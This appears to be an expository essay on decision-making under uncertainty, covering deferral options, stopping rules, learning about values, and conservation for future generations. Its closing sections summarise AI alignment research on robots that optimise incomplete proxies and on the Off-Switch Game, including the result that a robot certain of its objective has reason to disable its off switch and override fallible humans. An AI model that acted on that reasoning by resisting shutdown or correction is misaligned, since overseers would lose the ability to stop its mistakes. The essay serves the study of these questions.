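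The effect reverses if the lag between the decision and the payoff is long enough, because committing no longer ends the uncertainty. Delaney also cites earlier studies of projects that pay a perpetual stream of income, where this kind of uncertainty may also delay investment. A commitment to a set of values is more like those cases than like a project that pays a single sum, since its consequences last as long as the commitment does.

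The twofold margin itself does not carry over to questions of value. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the project's value never stops fluctuating, so the firm keeps getting new information. People learning about something that doesn't change have less and less reason to wait, like Bernanke's investor as the urn fills up.

### How well people judge the moment

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2007), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, tested whether people can find such a threshold without doing the mathematics. They gave 69 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, 80 investment opportunities each. For each one, the student saw a project's cost and a line showing its value, which started at the cost and changed five times a second. The student could click at any moment to earn the difference between value and cost. But the opportunity could vanish at any moment,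 and a student who had not yet clicked earned nothing. This *interim risk* replaced the interest rate as the reason to hurry.

Each student worked under one of four combinations of volatility, growth and interim risk. The best strategy was to invest when the project's value exceeded its cost by a certain percentage, called the premium. The two medium conditions had different settings but nearly the same optimal premium.

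| Condition | Best premium | Periods 1 to 20 | Periods 61 to 80 | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.9% | 15.6% | 19.8% | 18.2% |
| Medium A | 49.0% | 26.3% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Medium B | 49.9% | 30.9% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| High | 80.4% | 48.0% | 79.7% | 60.5% |

The average premiums were in the right order. Students in the low condition were close to the optimum overall, but the others committed too early, especially at first. In the last 20 periods, the medium groups still demanded only 76 and 79 percent of the optimal premium, although Oprea and colleagues describe them as within 90 percent of the prediction. The published version, *Learning to wait* (2009), reports the same pattern.

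In 56 percent of the periods, the opportunity vanished before the student invested. Leaving those periods out would have made the students look more impatient than they were, because those who held out for a high premium lost the opportunity more often. Oprea and colleagues therefore used a method from medical research that estimates survival times when some patients leave a study before dying.

The high group's final average is less impressive than it looks because the students' individual premiums varied so widely. Their standard deviation rose from 21 percentage points in the first 20 periods to 82 in the last 20, so some students were demanding far too much and others far too little. Waiting somewhat too long cost little in this condition, which may explain why the premiums did not converge with experience.

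Students raised their premium after investing too early and lowered it after missing an opportunity. Per dollar lost, they seemed to react more strongly to missed opportunities, though the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations, reacting more strongly to missed opportunities led closer to the optimum than reacting equally to both mistakes.

The experiment is encouraging about decisions people can practice, but less so about a single irreversible choice. The students could watch the line continue after they invested, and they had 80 chances to correct their habits. People who commit to a set of values once, and cannot see how the alternatives would have gone, are more like the students in the early periods, when the average premium in the high condition was three fifths of the best premium. The comparison is loose, since the students could see exactly what each project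 was worth.

### Paying a fee to reverse a choice

People need less evidence to make a choice if they can reverse it later. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2025) works out how much difference this makes when evidence arrives continuously. A buyer chooses between product A, whose value is known, and product B, which is worth either a high or a low amount. She can spend time or money on noisy information about B, for example by reading reviews. As in Wald's method, she takes A if the probability she assigns to B being worth the high amount falls low enough, takes B if it rises high enough, and keeps investigating in between. If she takes B, she gets more accurate information about it by using it, and she can exchange it for A by paying a fee.

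In the simplest version, the truth about B arrives all at once, at a random moment after the purchase. Let ρ (rho) be the rate at which the buyer discounts the future and λ (lambda) the rate at which the truth arrives. Xu and colleagues show that her first decision is the same as if she could never return B, but with B's low value, l, replaced by

[ρ/(ρ + λ)] × l + [λ/(ρ + λ)] × (value of A − fee).

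Suppose A is worth 60, B is worth either 100 or 20, and the fee is 10. If she discounts at 5 percent a year and the truth arrives at a rate of 45 percent a year, B's low value becomes 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (60 − 10) = 47. A bad purchase then leaves her 13 worse off than buying A, instead of 40. If she couldn't investigate first, she would take B whenever she thought it at least 25 percent likely to be good. Without the right to return it, she would need to be at least 50 percent sure. A fee of 30 would raise the requirement from 25 to 44 percent.

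The right to return B for a low fee therefore leads the buyer to make her first choice sooner. Raising the fee raises both of her thresholds, so she settles for A more readily and needs more favourable evidence before trying B. This agrees with the earlier rule that waiting is less valuable when a choice is easier to reverse. However, if the truth about B took decades to emerge, even a free return would do little to reduce the loss.

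In Xu and colleagues' model, a buyer puts less effort into learning about a product when the signals are very noisy, for example when they are right only 55 percent of the time. Buyers in the model can therefore have good reason to choose quickly, either because they can return the product cheaply or because further investigation would tell them little.

### Endless deferral

Under all these stopping rules, the losses from waiting eventually exceed the gains. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a 1983 puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock in which that never happens. An ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter wine improves forever. The puzzle is when its owner should drink it. Every day, it is better to wait until tomorrow, but an owner who always waits never enjoys the wine.

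*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses a version in which waiting is unpleasant. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven in exchange for one day in Hell. The man accepts, and as he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. He accepts this offer every evening, so he spends eternity in Hell while his unused days in Heaven accumulate. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that his mistake is judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

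They then describe a case that this advice does not solve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and God will expel Eve from the Garden if she takes infinitely many of them. Taking any particular piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, but if she follows this reasoning for every piece, she loses the Garden. If she has to choose all the pieces at once, she should reject the reasoning and take some finite number. But no finite number is best, because one more piece would always be better.

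Pollock's wine keeps improving with age, so there is no best day to drink it. Where there is no best option, Arntzenius and colleagues recommend ranking the options instead of looking for the rational one. A deadline of ten years is better than one of five, and any deadline is better than never drinking the wine. This advice is more satisfactory if the wine's quality has an upper limit. If the gap between its quality and that limit halves every ten years, an owner who drinks it after 70 years gets more than 99 percent of the possible quality. If there is no limit, any deadline is arbitrary, even one of a million years.

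A deadline also has to be binding. Eve may resolve to take a million pieces and then stop, but after the millionth she will have the same reason to take another. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that a plan helps her only if she can't revise it. If she cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice has no effect on her later ones, they accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. They write that such people suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

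Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence and argues that such disasters can count against a theory of rational choice even if they happen only to people who cannot bind themselves. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that Eve can be exploited through a series of trades, much like someone with circular preferences, although nothing seems wrong with hers.

The difficulty also arises when a different person makes each decision. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding whether Eve should take one particular piece. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others and so should recommend taking piece 37. If the advisers think alike, adviser 37 could treat refusing as evidence that the others will refuse too, but Arntzenius and colleagues reject this as a reason to refuse because one adviser's refusal would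 not cause the others'. Successive generations deciding whether to postpone a commitment once more may be in a similar position, except that an earlier generation can sometimes bind a later one.

For people who are unsure of their values, binding has the drawback of being an irreversible commitment itself, to a date they chose when they knew less than they will know when it arrives. In Eve's case, binding must also be extremely reliable, because if she has even a tiny independent chance of breaking her resolution at each later piece, she is certain to break it infinitely often. Weak resolve helps the owner of the wine, because someone who has a one in a thousand chance of giving in each day will almost certainly drink it eventually, after about a thousand days on average.

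A rising storage cost can give the owner a reason to stop waiting, even without a binding plan. Suppose the wine gains one unit of quality every year. If storage costs a constant half a unit a year, waiting always brings a net gain. But if storage costs 0.05 units in the first year, 0.1 in the second and so on, the yearly cost equals the yearly gain in year 20, and the owner has no reason to keep the wine any longer.

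Interim risk can do the same. If a bottle has a 2 percent chance of breaking each year, the owner of a wine whose value starts at zero and rises by one unit a year should drink it after about 50 years. But if the wine's value grows by 5 percent a year, the growth outpaces the risk, and waiting always raises the expected value. After 200 years, the expected value is about 300 times the original, although the bottle has less than a 2 percent chance of still being intact.

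In the signal example, a constant cost per signal is enough to make stopping worthwhile, because the gains from inquiry shrink. At a lead of 9, the chance of error is 0.05 percent. If an error costs as much as 5,000 signals, removing that chance would save the equivalent of about 2.4 signals, but extending the lead to 10 would take about 2.5 on average. The town will therefore still want to stop when it reaches a lead of 9, and does not need to bind itself in advance. The puzzle of the wine returns only if inquiry costs nothing, its gains do not shrink, or the loss from an error is infinite.

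## Learning about values rather than facts

A town considering a reservoir may be unsure what electricity will cost, or unsure how much a wild valley matters. The two-period model represents both uncertainties with the same symbol, θ. But people can check a price forecast against later prices, whereas they can judge a change in their values only by the values they hold when they judge it. So it is less obvious that learning about values improves decisions the way learning about facts does.

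### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that getting free evidence before a decision never lowers a rational person's expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might change the decision. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a $1 bet on a racehorse that earns the bettor $1 if the horse wins. Suppose the horse has an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster forecasts a win 40 percent of the time, and the horse wins 80 percent of the time when he does and 30 percent when he doesn't. A bettor who listens will bet only after a favourable forecast, and so gains an average of 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) dollars, or 24 cents. A particular tip may mislead, but the bettor can't expect to lose by hearing it, for the same reason that quasi-option value is never negative.

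The theorem applies only when evidence is free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that this means it takes no time and forgoes no opportunities, as well as requiring no money. Anyone who has to wait for evidence must therefore subtract the cost of delay from its value. Looking must also leave the facts as they are. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a comedy film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it to check. Finally, people must expect to draw the right conclusion from what they see and then act on it. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has no reason to want an experiment, because his captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment reveals.

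Good's proof also relies on a decision theory that separates acts from states of the world. Richard Jeffrey's theory does not separate them, and ranks an act by how good it would be to learn that one will do it. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if a psychological test predicted that the chooser would take it alone. Someone who follows Jeffrey's theory takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Skyrms explains that this chooser would refuse a free look inside, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and that would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

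Ahmed and Salow add a case in which the evidence itself causes the problem. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and a viewer can tell its position only to within one step. If it points to 53, the viewer can tell only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so the viewer will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 on an even number, and will lose because 53 is odd. If the hand points to an even number, the viewer will bet on odd and lose again. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like this. If it can, people who examine their own values may be misled in a similar way, since introspection is hardly more exact than a glance at a clock.

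Skyrms shows that Good's theorem, which seems to concern observation, also covers a person who merely thinks about a subject and may have an insight. This matters for moral inquiry, which consists largely of thinking. The theorem applies if the person regards the coming change of mind as learning. Formally, the person's present probability for a claim, given that they will later assign it a probability of 0.8, must be 0.8, and likewise for every other number. Their present probability then equals the average of the probabilities they may later hold, and Good's result follows. So a moral argument can count as evidence, but only for someone who trusts their future judgement in this way.

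### Splitting an act into variants

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, set out to prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for uncertainty about values. In their introductory example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange they have found. At first, each considers only dividing the fruit or fighting for all of it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that gives both what they want.

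In the formal model, a person *refines* an act A by distinguishing two ways of carrying it out. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values the person will give the two variants after thinking about them, and let q be the chance that A, if done, would take the first form. (This q is unrelated to the chance of discovering a mistake.) London and Mohseni require today's valuation of the act to equal the expected later one:

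U₀(A) = E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂].

They call this the refinement reflection principle. A person who values an act at 10 but expects to value it at 12 after reflection violates the principle, and should value it at 12 now. The principle also excludes cases like Newcomb's problem, where the chooser expects to value taking only the opaque box less after looking than before. This exclusion matters because London and Mohseni use a theory derived from Jeffrey's, in which Good's theorem can fail.

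They also assume that the person thinks the two variants might differ in value, so refining the best available act has a strictly positive expected value. This is because the larger of two different numbers always exceeds a weighted average of them, so someone who can choose the better variant does better than someone who accepts the mixture.

Suppose the town values a reservoir at 10 but has not thought about where to put it. It then distinguishes an upper site, where a reservoir would be worth 14, from a lower site, where it would be worth 6. Without the distinction, the town would have been equally likely to build at either. The average is still 10, as the principle requires, but the town can now choose the upper site and gain 4. The gain depends on having that choice. If the rock will bear a dam at only one of the sites, learning which site that is helps the town only if it would rather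 drop the project than build at the lower site.

Thinking takes time, so London and Mohseni also consider refinements that each cost c. They assume that the expected gain falls with each refinement and approaches zero. The best policy is then to keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least c. If successive refinements bring 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and each costs 1, the town should refine three times, gaining 7 at a total cost of 3, for a net gain of 4. Stopping after two would be equally good, because the third refinement's gain equals its cost. If each refinement cost 5, the town should not refine at all.

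Like other stopping rules that look only one step ahead, this one can end an inquiry too soon when its assumption fails. Suppose the first distinction is worth only 0.5 but makes possible a second worth 4. Together they are worth 4.5 and cost 2, but a town following the rule would never make the first. Moral insights may well come in this order, since people often have to notice that something matters before they can ask what follows from it.

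### Whether the values get better

The arborist wanted seeds both before and after reflecting. The town, too, may have cared about the same things all along and not noticed that the sites differed. In both cases, the gain comes from having finer options, and the theorem does not require values to improve. A town whose incomplete values leave out the landscape could compare fifty sites and choose the one with the cheapest power, which might be in the most beautiful valley. Each comparison would still count as a gain by the town's own values.

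London and Mohseni allow reflection to bring out considerations that a person had overlooked, since the values of the variants are new judgements. To see what such judgements contribute on their own, suppose the town is rethinking how much reservoirs matter at all. It is equally likely to conclude that a reservoir is worth 14 or 6, wherever it stands. The variants no longer differ in value, so the theorem does not apply, and the gain depends on the town's alternatives. If a wind farm is worth 9, the town will build the reservoir in the first case and the wind farm in the second, for an average of 11.5, which is 1.5 more than the reservoir's expected value of 10. If the wind farm is worth only 5, the town will build the reservoir either way and gain nothing from reflection. A pure change in values therefore gives only what Good's theorem gives for facts, a gain that is never negative and may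 be zero.

London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, refining and then maximising. But their theorem does not assume irreversibility, and without it people could often refine after acting. If the town picks a site blindly, half the time it will build at the worse one, which is worth 8 less. By the earlier rule for mistakes that can be undone, comparing the sites first, at a delay cost of 2, is worthwhile only if moving the reservoir would cost more than 4.

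Finer options can also spare people from deciding how to weigh their values. London and Mohseni describe someone committed to both honesty and compassion who faces an act that serves one and an alternative that serves the other. If one variant of the act is better on both counts, the person can choose it without deciding how to weigh honesty against compassion. They prove that this happens with positive probability if the person's beliefs allow for that possibility, which adds little to the assumption. The possibility is still a reason to look for such a variant before fixing any particular weighting.

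London and Mohseni find similar gains in conflicts between people, where Good's theorem can fail because opponents react to what one learns. If the arborist and the baker each get half of the undivided orange, but each cares about only one part and those parts differ, separating the parts gives each of them twice as much of what they want. Separating the parts would bring no such gain if both cared about them in the same proportions. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, London and Mohseni prove that refinement raises the expected total payoff at the best equilibrium, provided the players think their interests might partly coincide. The result doesn't extend to chess or poker, whose rules guarantee that the players' interests never coincide.

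### The price of moral information

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill and the philosophers Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord treat the answer to a moral question as information that people may have reason to pay for. Their general approach is to weight how strongly each moral view favours an option by how likely that view is to be right. The value of an answer is then how much it is expected to improve the decision it informs.

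Suppose a foundation can spend its budget on helping poor people, which brings 10 units of value on every moral view it takes seriously. It could instead help farm animals, which would bring 30 units if their suffering matters greatly and none if it doesn't. The foundation thinks there is a 30 percent chance that their suffering matters greatly, so helping animals has an expected value of 9 units, and it would choose to help poor people. If it could learn which view was right before choosing, its expected value would be 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 units. If the good it does is proportional to what it spends, it should be willing to spend up to 37.5 percent of its budget on finding out, because the remaining 62.5 percent would still bring an average of 10 units.

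No inquiry will settle the question with certainty. If its verdict is right 70 percent of the time, a verdict that animals matter greatly raises the probability that they do to 50 percent, which is enough to change the decision. The expected value with the inquiry is then 12.1, so the inquiry is worth at most 17 percent of the budget. But if the foundation had started at 5 percent, the same verdict would raise the probability only to 11 percent. The foundation would still help poor people, so the inquiry would be worthless to it. For people who are nearly sure of their values, inquiry is worth something only if it can produce unusually strong arguments.

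The calculation compares 30 units on one moral view with 10 on another, and it isn't clear what could justify this. If the foundation used 300 instead of 30, it would already favour animals, and learning the answer would be worth only about 7 percent of its budget. This difficulty does not arise for facts, because the foundation judges every outcome by the same values.

### When later generations may want something else

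Often the people who will live with a decision are not the ones who make it. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, ask how fast a society should use up a fixed resource when its successors may care about the resource more or less than it does. In their first model, such as a model of oil, people benefit only from consuming the resource. At some unknown date, the benefit from any amount consumed is multiplied by 1 + α, with probability q, or by 1 − β, with probability 1 − q. The average multiplier is

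Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If Γ is 1, the society should use the resource as fast as it would if preferences were certain to stay the same. Uncertainty alone gives it no reason to conserve more, even if people are averse to risk in what they consume. It should conserve more only if it expects its successors to care more on average.

Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Global Environmental Risks*, give a two-period version in which two generations share 100 units, and each generation's benefit is the logarithm of the amount it consumes. If preferences don't change, each generation should get 50 units. If the second generation's benefit is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5, the division stays the same. If the multiplier is equally likely to be 1.5 or 1, its expected value, Γ, is 1.25, and the first generation should use about 44 units and leave 56.

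This seems to contradict the two-period model of the valley, in which uncertainty about its worth could justify waiting even when flooding looked better on average. But in the oil model, news changes no decision. The second generation uses up whatever it inherits, however much it cares, so there is no quasi-option value. Chichilnisky and Heal also describe a choice between preserving and destroying an asset, where news can matter. Suppose preservation costs 1 now, and the asset will later be worth either 10 or −10, with equal probability. If later people had to keep it, preservation would lose 1 on average. But they can destroy it in the bad case, so preserving it now is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4. The present generation should therefore conserve the asset, even though its value is as likely to fall as to rise.

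People may value the remaining stock of a resource, such as a forest or a landscape, as well as what they take from it. Beltratti and colleagues find that, in this case, uncertainty about how much future generations will value the stock can lead to more conservation, less, or the same amount. If future generations are unlikely enough to value it more, society should conserve less than it would if preferences were certain not to change.

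According to *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), the value of keeping an asset for people with unknown preferences is, under certain conditions, equivalent to a lower discount rate on future benefits. In the two-period case, with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit 20 years away counts for about 55 percent of the same benefit today. If Γ is 1.25, it counts for about 69 percent, as it would at a discount rate of 1.9 percent. If Γ is 0.75, the equivalent rate rises to about 4.5 percent. A single expected rise in appreciation changes the equivalent rate by different amounts for different dates. For the rate to be about one percentage point lower at every date, people would have to expect appreciation to grow by about 1 percent every year.

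In all these models, what later people should have is determined by what they will prefer. Beltratti and colleagues mention that our successors may live in a more artificial world and be pleased with it, in which case they would need less wilderness. But people whose ancestors cut down the forests may be content without them because they have never seen one. Someone who thinks wilderness matters for its own sake would consider those successors mistaken, and would not accept their contentment as a reason to leave them less wilderness.

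### Drift and learning

People's values can also change for reasons unrelated to learning, such as fashion, fatigue or manipulation. A longer inquiry leaves more time for such drift. London and Mohseni's reflection principle does not exclude it, because the principle constrains only the average of the values people expect to hold later. A town that values the reservoir at 10 and expects to value it at 14 or 6 with equal probability satisfies the principle, whether the change will come from good arguments or from which of two speakers happens to go last.

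Whether the change of mind is learning or drift matters for the decision. Suppose the alternative to the reservoir is a wind farm worth 9. If the change is learning, the town gains 1.5 from it. If it is drift, the reservoir is still worth 10, but the town will build it only half the time and settle for the wind farm the other half, for an average of 9.5 and a loss of 0.5. Reflection is then worthwhile only if the chance that the change would be learning is above 25 percent. The threshold would be higher if drift could lead the town to something much worse than a wind farm.

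Skyrms's condition is stricter than the reflection principle and does exclude drift. It requires that people would adopt the later opinion now if they knew what it would be. If a town learned today that the last orator would favour the reservoir, it would have no reason to value the reservoir more.

This test is harder to apply to choices that transform the person who makes them, such as having a child. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) and L. A. Paul (2014) have examined such choices. A parent may come to value family life above everything else, but might have been just as glad of their freedom had they remained childless. If a person would approve of either choice after making it, their approval is poor evidence that the choice was right. London and Mohseni set such transformations aside and model only cases in which people work out more precisely what they are already committed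 to.

That restriction answers the objection for the theorem, but it excludes many of the moral changes people most want from inquiry. A slaveholder who came to oppose slavery, for example, did more than make an existing commitment more specific. To judge such a change, inquirers can ask whether it came from reasons the earlier self could have understood, and whether people who started with different values reached the same view. Neither test is conclusive, since people can agree, for instance, because they all heard the same propaganda. But both are better guides than how convinced the inquirers feel at the end.

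### Error without moral truth

The argument for waiting works only if a commitment to values can be a mistake. An anti-realist, who denies that there are moral truths independent of what people care about, may ask what would make it a mistake. If no values are correct, a later generation that reverses our commitment has different values, but not better ones.

One reply is that people can be wrong by their own standards. The baker who fought for the whole orange would have been mistaken about what served his purposes, whether or not there is any moral truth. Someone's values may also leave out something they would care about as soon as they noticed it. London and Mohseni's theorem requires only that people can be wrong in this way, because it measures the gain by the person's own valuations. Many anti-realists go further and count a value as an error if the person would give it up after learning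 more and thinking clearly.

This reply preserves a reason for inquiry but may weaken the case for a very long one. If a person could reach several incompatible views by equally careful reflection, depending on which arguments came first, none of those views is the answer that inquiry was supposed to find. Once reflection has removed confusions and oversights, further reflection may only replace one acceptable view with another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a related problem. People who think that moral judgements are desires rather than beliefs have to explain how being unsure of a moral judgement differs from caring only a little about it.

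People can also be unsure whether there are moral truths. Inquiry still has value for someone who thinks anti-realism, the view that there are none, is 60 percent likely. If reflection would be worth 10 units with a moral truth to find, and 2 units without one because it would still remove confusions, its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 units.

### People who are already sure

Someone confident in their values may consider it dangerous to be open to changing them. Suppose a person is 99 percent sure that a commitment is right, and that holding a wrong one would do 100 units of harm. If inquiry would expose a mistake half the time, it prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5 units of harm on average. But if inquiry has more than about a 0.5 percent chance of talking the person out of a sound commitment, it does more harm than good, even before counting any harm from delay.

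The calculation is valid, but groups with incompatible values can all make it. If ten such groups are each 99 percent sure, at least nine are wrong, and each of those would be using the same argument to protect its mistake. Members of each group therefore need a reason to think their confidence is better founded than the other groups'. People can also reduce the danger without giving up inquiry, for example by hearing the arguments but agreeing to change course only after the conclusion has survived several years of criticism.

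Neither reply will persuade someone who is completely certain. Skyrms's condition requires the average of the probabilities they may later hold to equal their present probability. If their present probability is 100 percent, every later one must be 100 percent too, so they can only regard a future change of mind as corruption.

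## How a fixed value blocks its own correction

People who are certain of their values see no need for anyone who might correct them. If the values are incomplete, this does two kinds of harm: people neglect whatever their values leave out, and they have no way to notice the neglect and repair it. Either harm can occur without the other. A town that ignores its landscape but holds open elections suffers only from the neglect, which voters may soon correct. If a town has excellent values but no way to change them, it loses nothing until something comes up that nobody had thought of.

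### What an omission costs

Suppose the town can divide 100 units of money between electricity (x) and landscape (y), but it counts only electricity and so spends everything on it. How much the town loses depends on how well one good can replace the other.

| What the two goods are really worth | Best possible | Everything spent on x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 100 | 100 | none |
| √x + √y | 14.1 | 10 | 29% |
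| x × y | 2,500 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, electricity can fully replace landscape, so the omission does no harm. In the second, each additional unit of either good adds less benefit, but each good is worth having by itself. In the third, neither good has any value without the other.

The contrast is sharper when there are more goods. With ten goods, leaving one out loses about 5 percent of the value if their square roots are added, but still loses all of it if the goods are multiplied. Some protection for the neglected good therefore matters most when the goods are multiplied. If a law reserves 10 units for the landscape, the town's loss falls from 29 to 11 percent in the second row and from 100 to 64 percent in the third.

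### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such omissions. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but can change it only through a robot. The human gives the robot a proxy objective that includes some of these attributes but omits at least one. The human always prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever. The robot changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can get, or keeps raising it without end.

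If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot could otherwise convert what was left of it into something the proxy counts. That is not always a disaster, as the first row of the table shows. The main theorem identifies when it is. Choose any level of utility for the human, however low. The robot will eventually push the human below it, whatever method it uses, if two conditions hold:

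- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Perfect replacements violate the first condition, since the robot can trade one for the other forever without making the human worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if, among other things, each further unit of an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it uses, with no lower limit. The second condition restricts the theorem more than its wording suggests, because an unlimited loss requires something that can keep getting worse, such as a debt. The town's landscape could not fall below zero, so the loss from the omission in the second row stopped at 29 percent.

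Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the platform starts with 1 unit of each of these and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Shifting attention towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four amounts are 5. A trial that stopped at that point would have looked like a success. But the robot continues, and the platform ends up with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement, no diversity or well-being, and a total of 14.1.

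The designers could avoid this if the robot held the omitted attributes constant, but the robot would need to know what they were. They could instead revise the proxy at regular intervals. Revision doesn't help if the robot may destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. In that case, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. But if everything the robot takes from the omitted attributes goes to the others, the designers can choose the attributes that are currently most worth increasing, let the robot work on them for a while, and choose again. On the platform, they would start with revenue and engagement and stop when all four amounts reached 5.

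Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure brings steady improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react. They add that the robot must not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy. So an incomplete objective can still be useful to people who keep revising it, but it becomes dangerous when they can't.

### How narrow the target is

The danger is greater if only a few kinds of future are good. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future will hold almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, including people's standards for revising it. For example, a species that shared nearly all human values but hardly ever got bored might use its resources to repeat a single wonderful experience with trivial variations.

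In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply a similar argument to futures that people would choose for themselves. They imagine a hundred billion free and happy people who have abolished war and restored nature. This society might still lose most of the value it could have had if it kept conscious digital beings as property or was wrong about what makes a life go well. Its citizens might be perfectly content, so no complaints would reveal the mistake.

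Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be several factors multiplied together. Their toy model has five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand is worth 0.48. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is also worth only 0.03. If value were the average of the factors, the same future would be worth 0.73.

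The result also depends on the factors being independent. A society that treats digital beings well may do so because it reasons carefully, in which case it would probably do better on the other factors too. If all five factors were always equal, the average future would be worth 0.17, and about 13 percent of futures would be worth more than 0.5, compared with fewer than one in a thousand if the factors are independent.

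Besides using this model, Moorhouse and MacAskill classify moral views as "fussy" if they count few futures as nearly the best, and "easygoing" if they count many. A view on which value grows in proportion to the resources well used is fussy, because a civilisation that filled only our galaxy would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Views that set an upper limit on value can also be fussy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small a part of the total that it still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and the view measures good and bad things separately, even a very small share of bad things can outweigh much of the good. They find that only a view that limits humanity's contribution and counts good and bad things together is plausibly easygoing, and they consider such views implausible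 for other reasons.

They acknowledge an uncomfortable consequence of their conclusion. They define one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50 percent chance of the first, with human extinction otherwise, is preferable to the second for certain. If most futures that seem wonderful fall far short of the best, we should give up many of them for a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has a reason to think that more futures come close to the best.

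Some critics of Yudkowsky's claim have questioned whether powerful beings would pursue a fixed goal so relentlessly. Beings that have to compete must keep learning, so they might keep something like boredom whether or not anyone wanted them to. Others point out that the argument would also apply to differences among people. If a small difference in values is enough to make a future worthless, two human cultures may differ by that much, and so may one person before and after long reflection.

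A narrow target can strengthen or weaken the case for waiting. In the rough rule pqL > C, it raises p, the chance that present values are mistaken, and L, the loss from fixing them. But it may lower q, because an inquiry is less likely to find a small target. People who expect to miss the target may do more good by removing the flaws they can already see.

### Letting someone else decide

People can also correct a mistake by stopping whoever is making it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has a reason to let them. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

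A human who knows U and chooses rationally will allow the action only if U is positive, so letting the human decide is worth E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot decides by itself, the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). The robot's incentive to leave the off switch working is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This has the same form as quasi-option value, with the human's decision taking the place of the news. If U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, the two terms are 6 and 2, so Δ is 4, as it was for the town that waited to learn about the valley. If the robot is 99 percent sure that U is 10, Δ falls to 0.1. If it is certain, Δ is zero, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch alone, and even a slight inconvenience is a reason to disable it.

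Human error makes the incentive weaker. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half. Letting the human decide is then worth 10(p − e), while acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). The robot should defer only if

e < 1 − p.

A robot should defer to a human only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 60 percent sure should defer to someone who is wrong a third of the time, but a robot that is 99 percent sure should override anyone who is wrong more than once in a hundred decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot that is certain should override anyone who is ever wrong.

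A machine is sometimes right to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. They also find that a robot made more uncertain than its evidence warrants will leave its off switch working but will be less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from.

Their detailed results assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human errs less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these assumptions as typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The central result for a rational human does not depend on either assumption.

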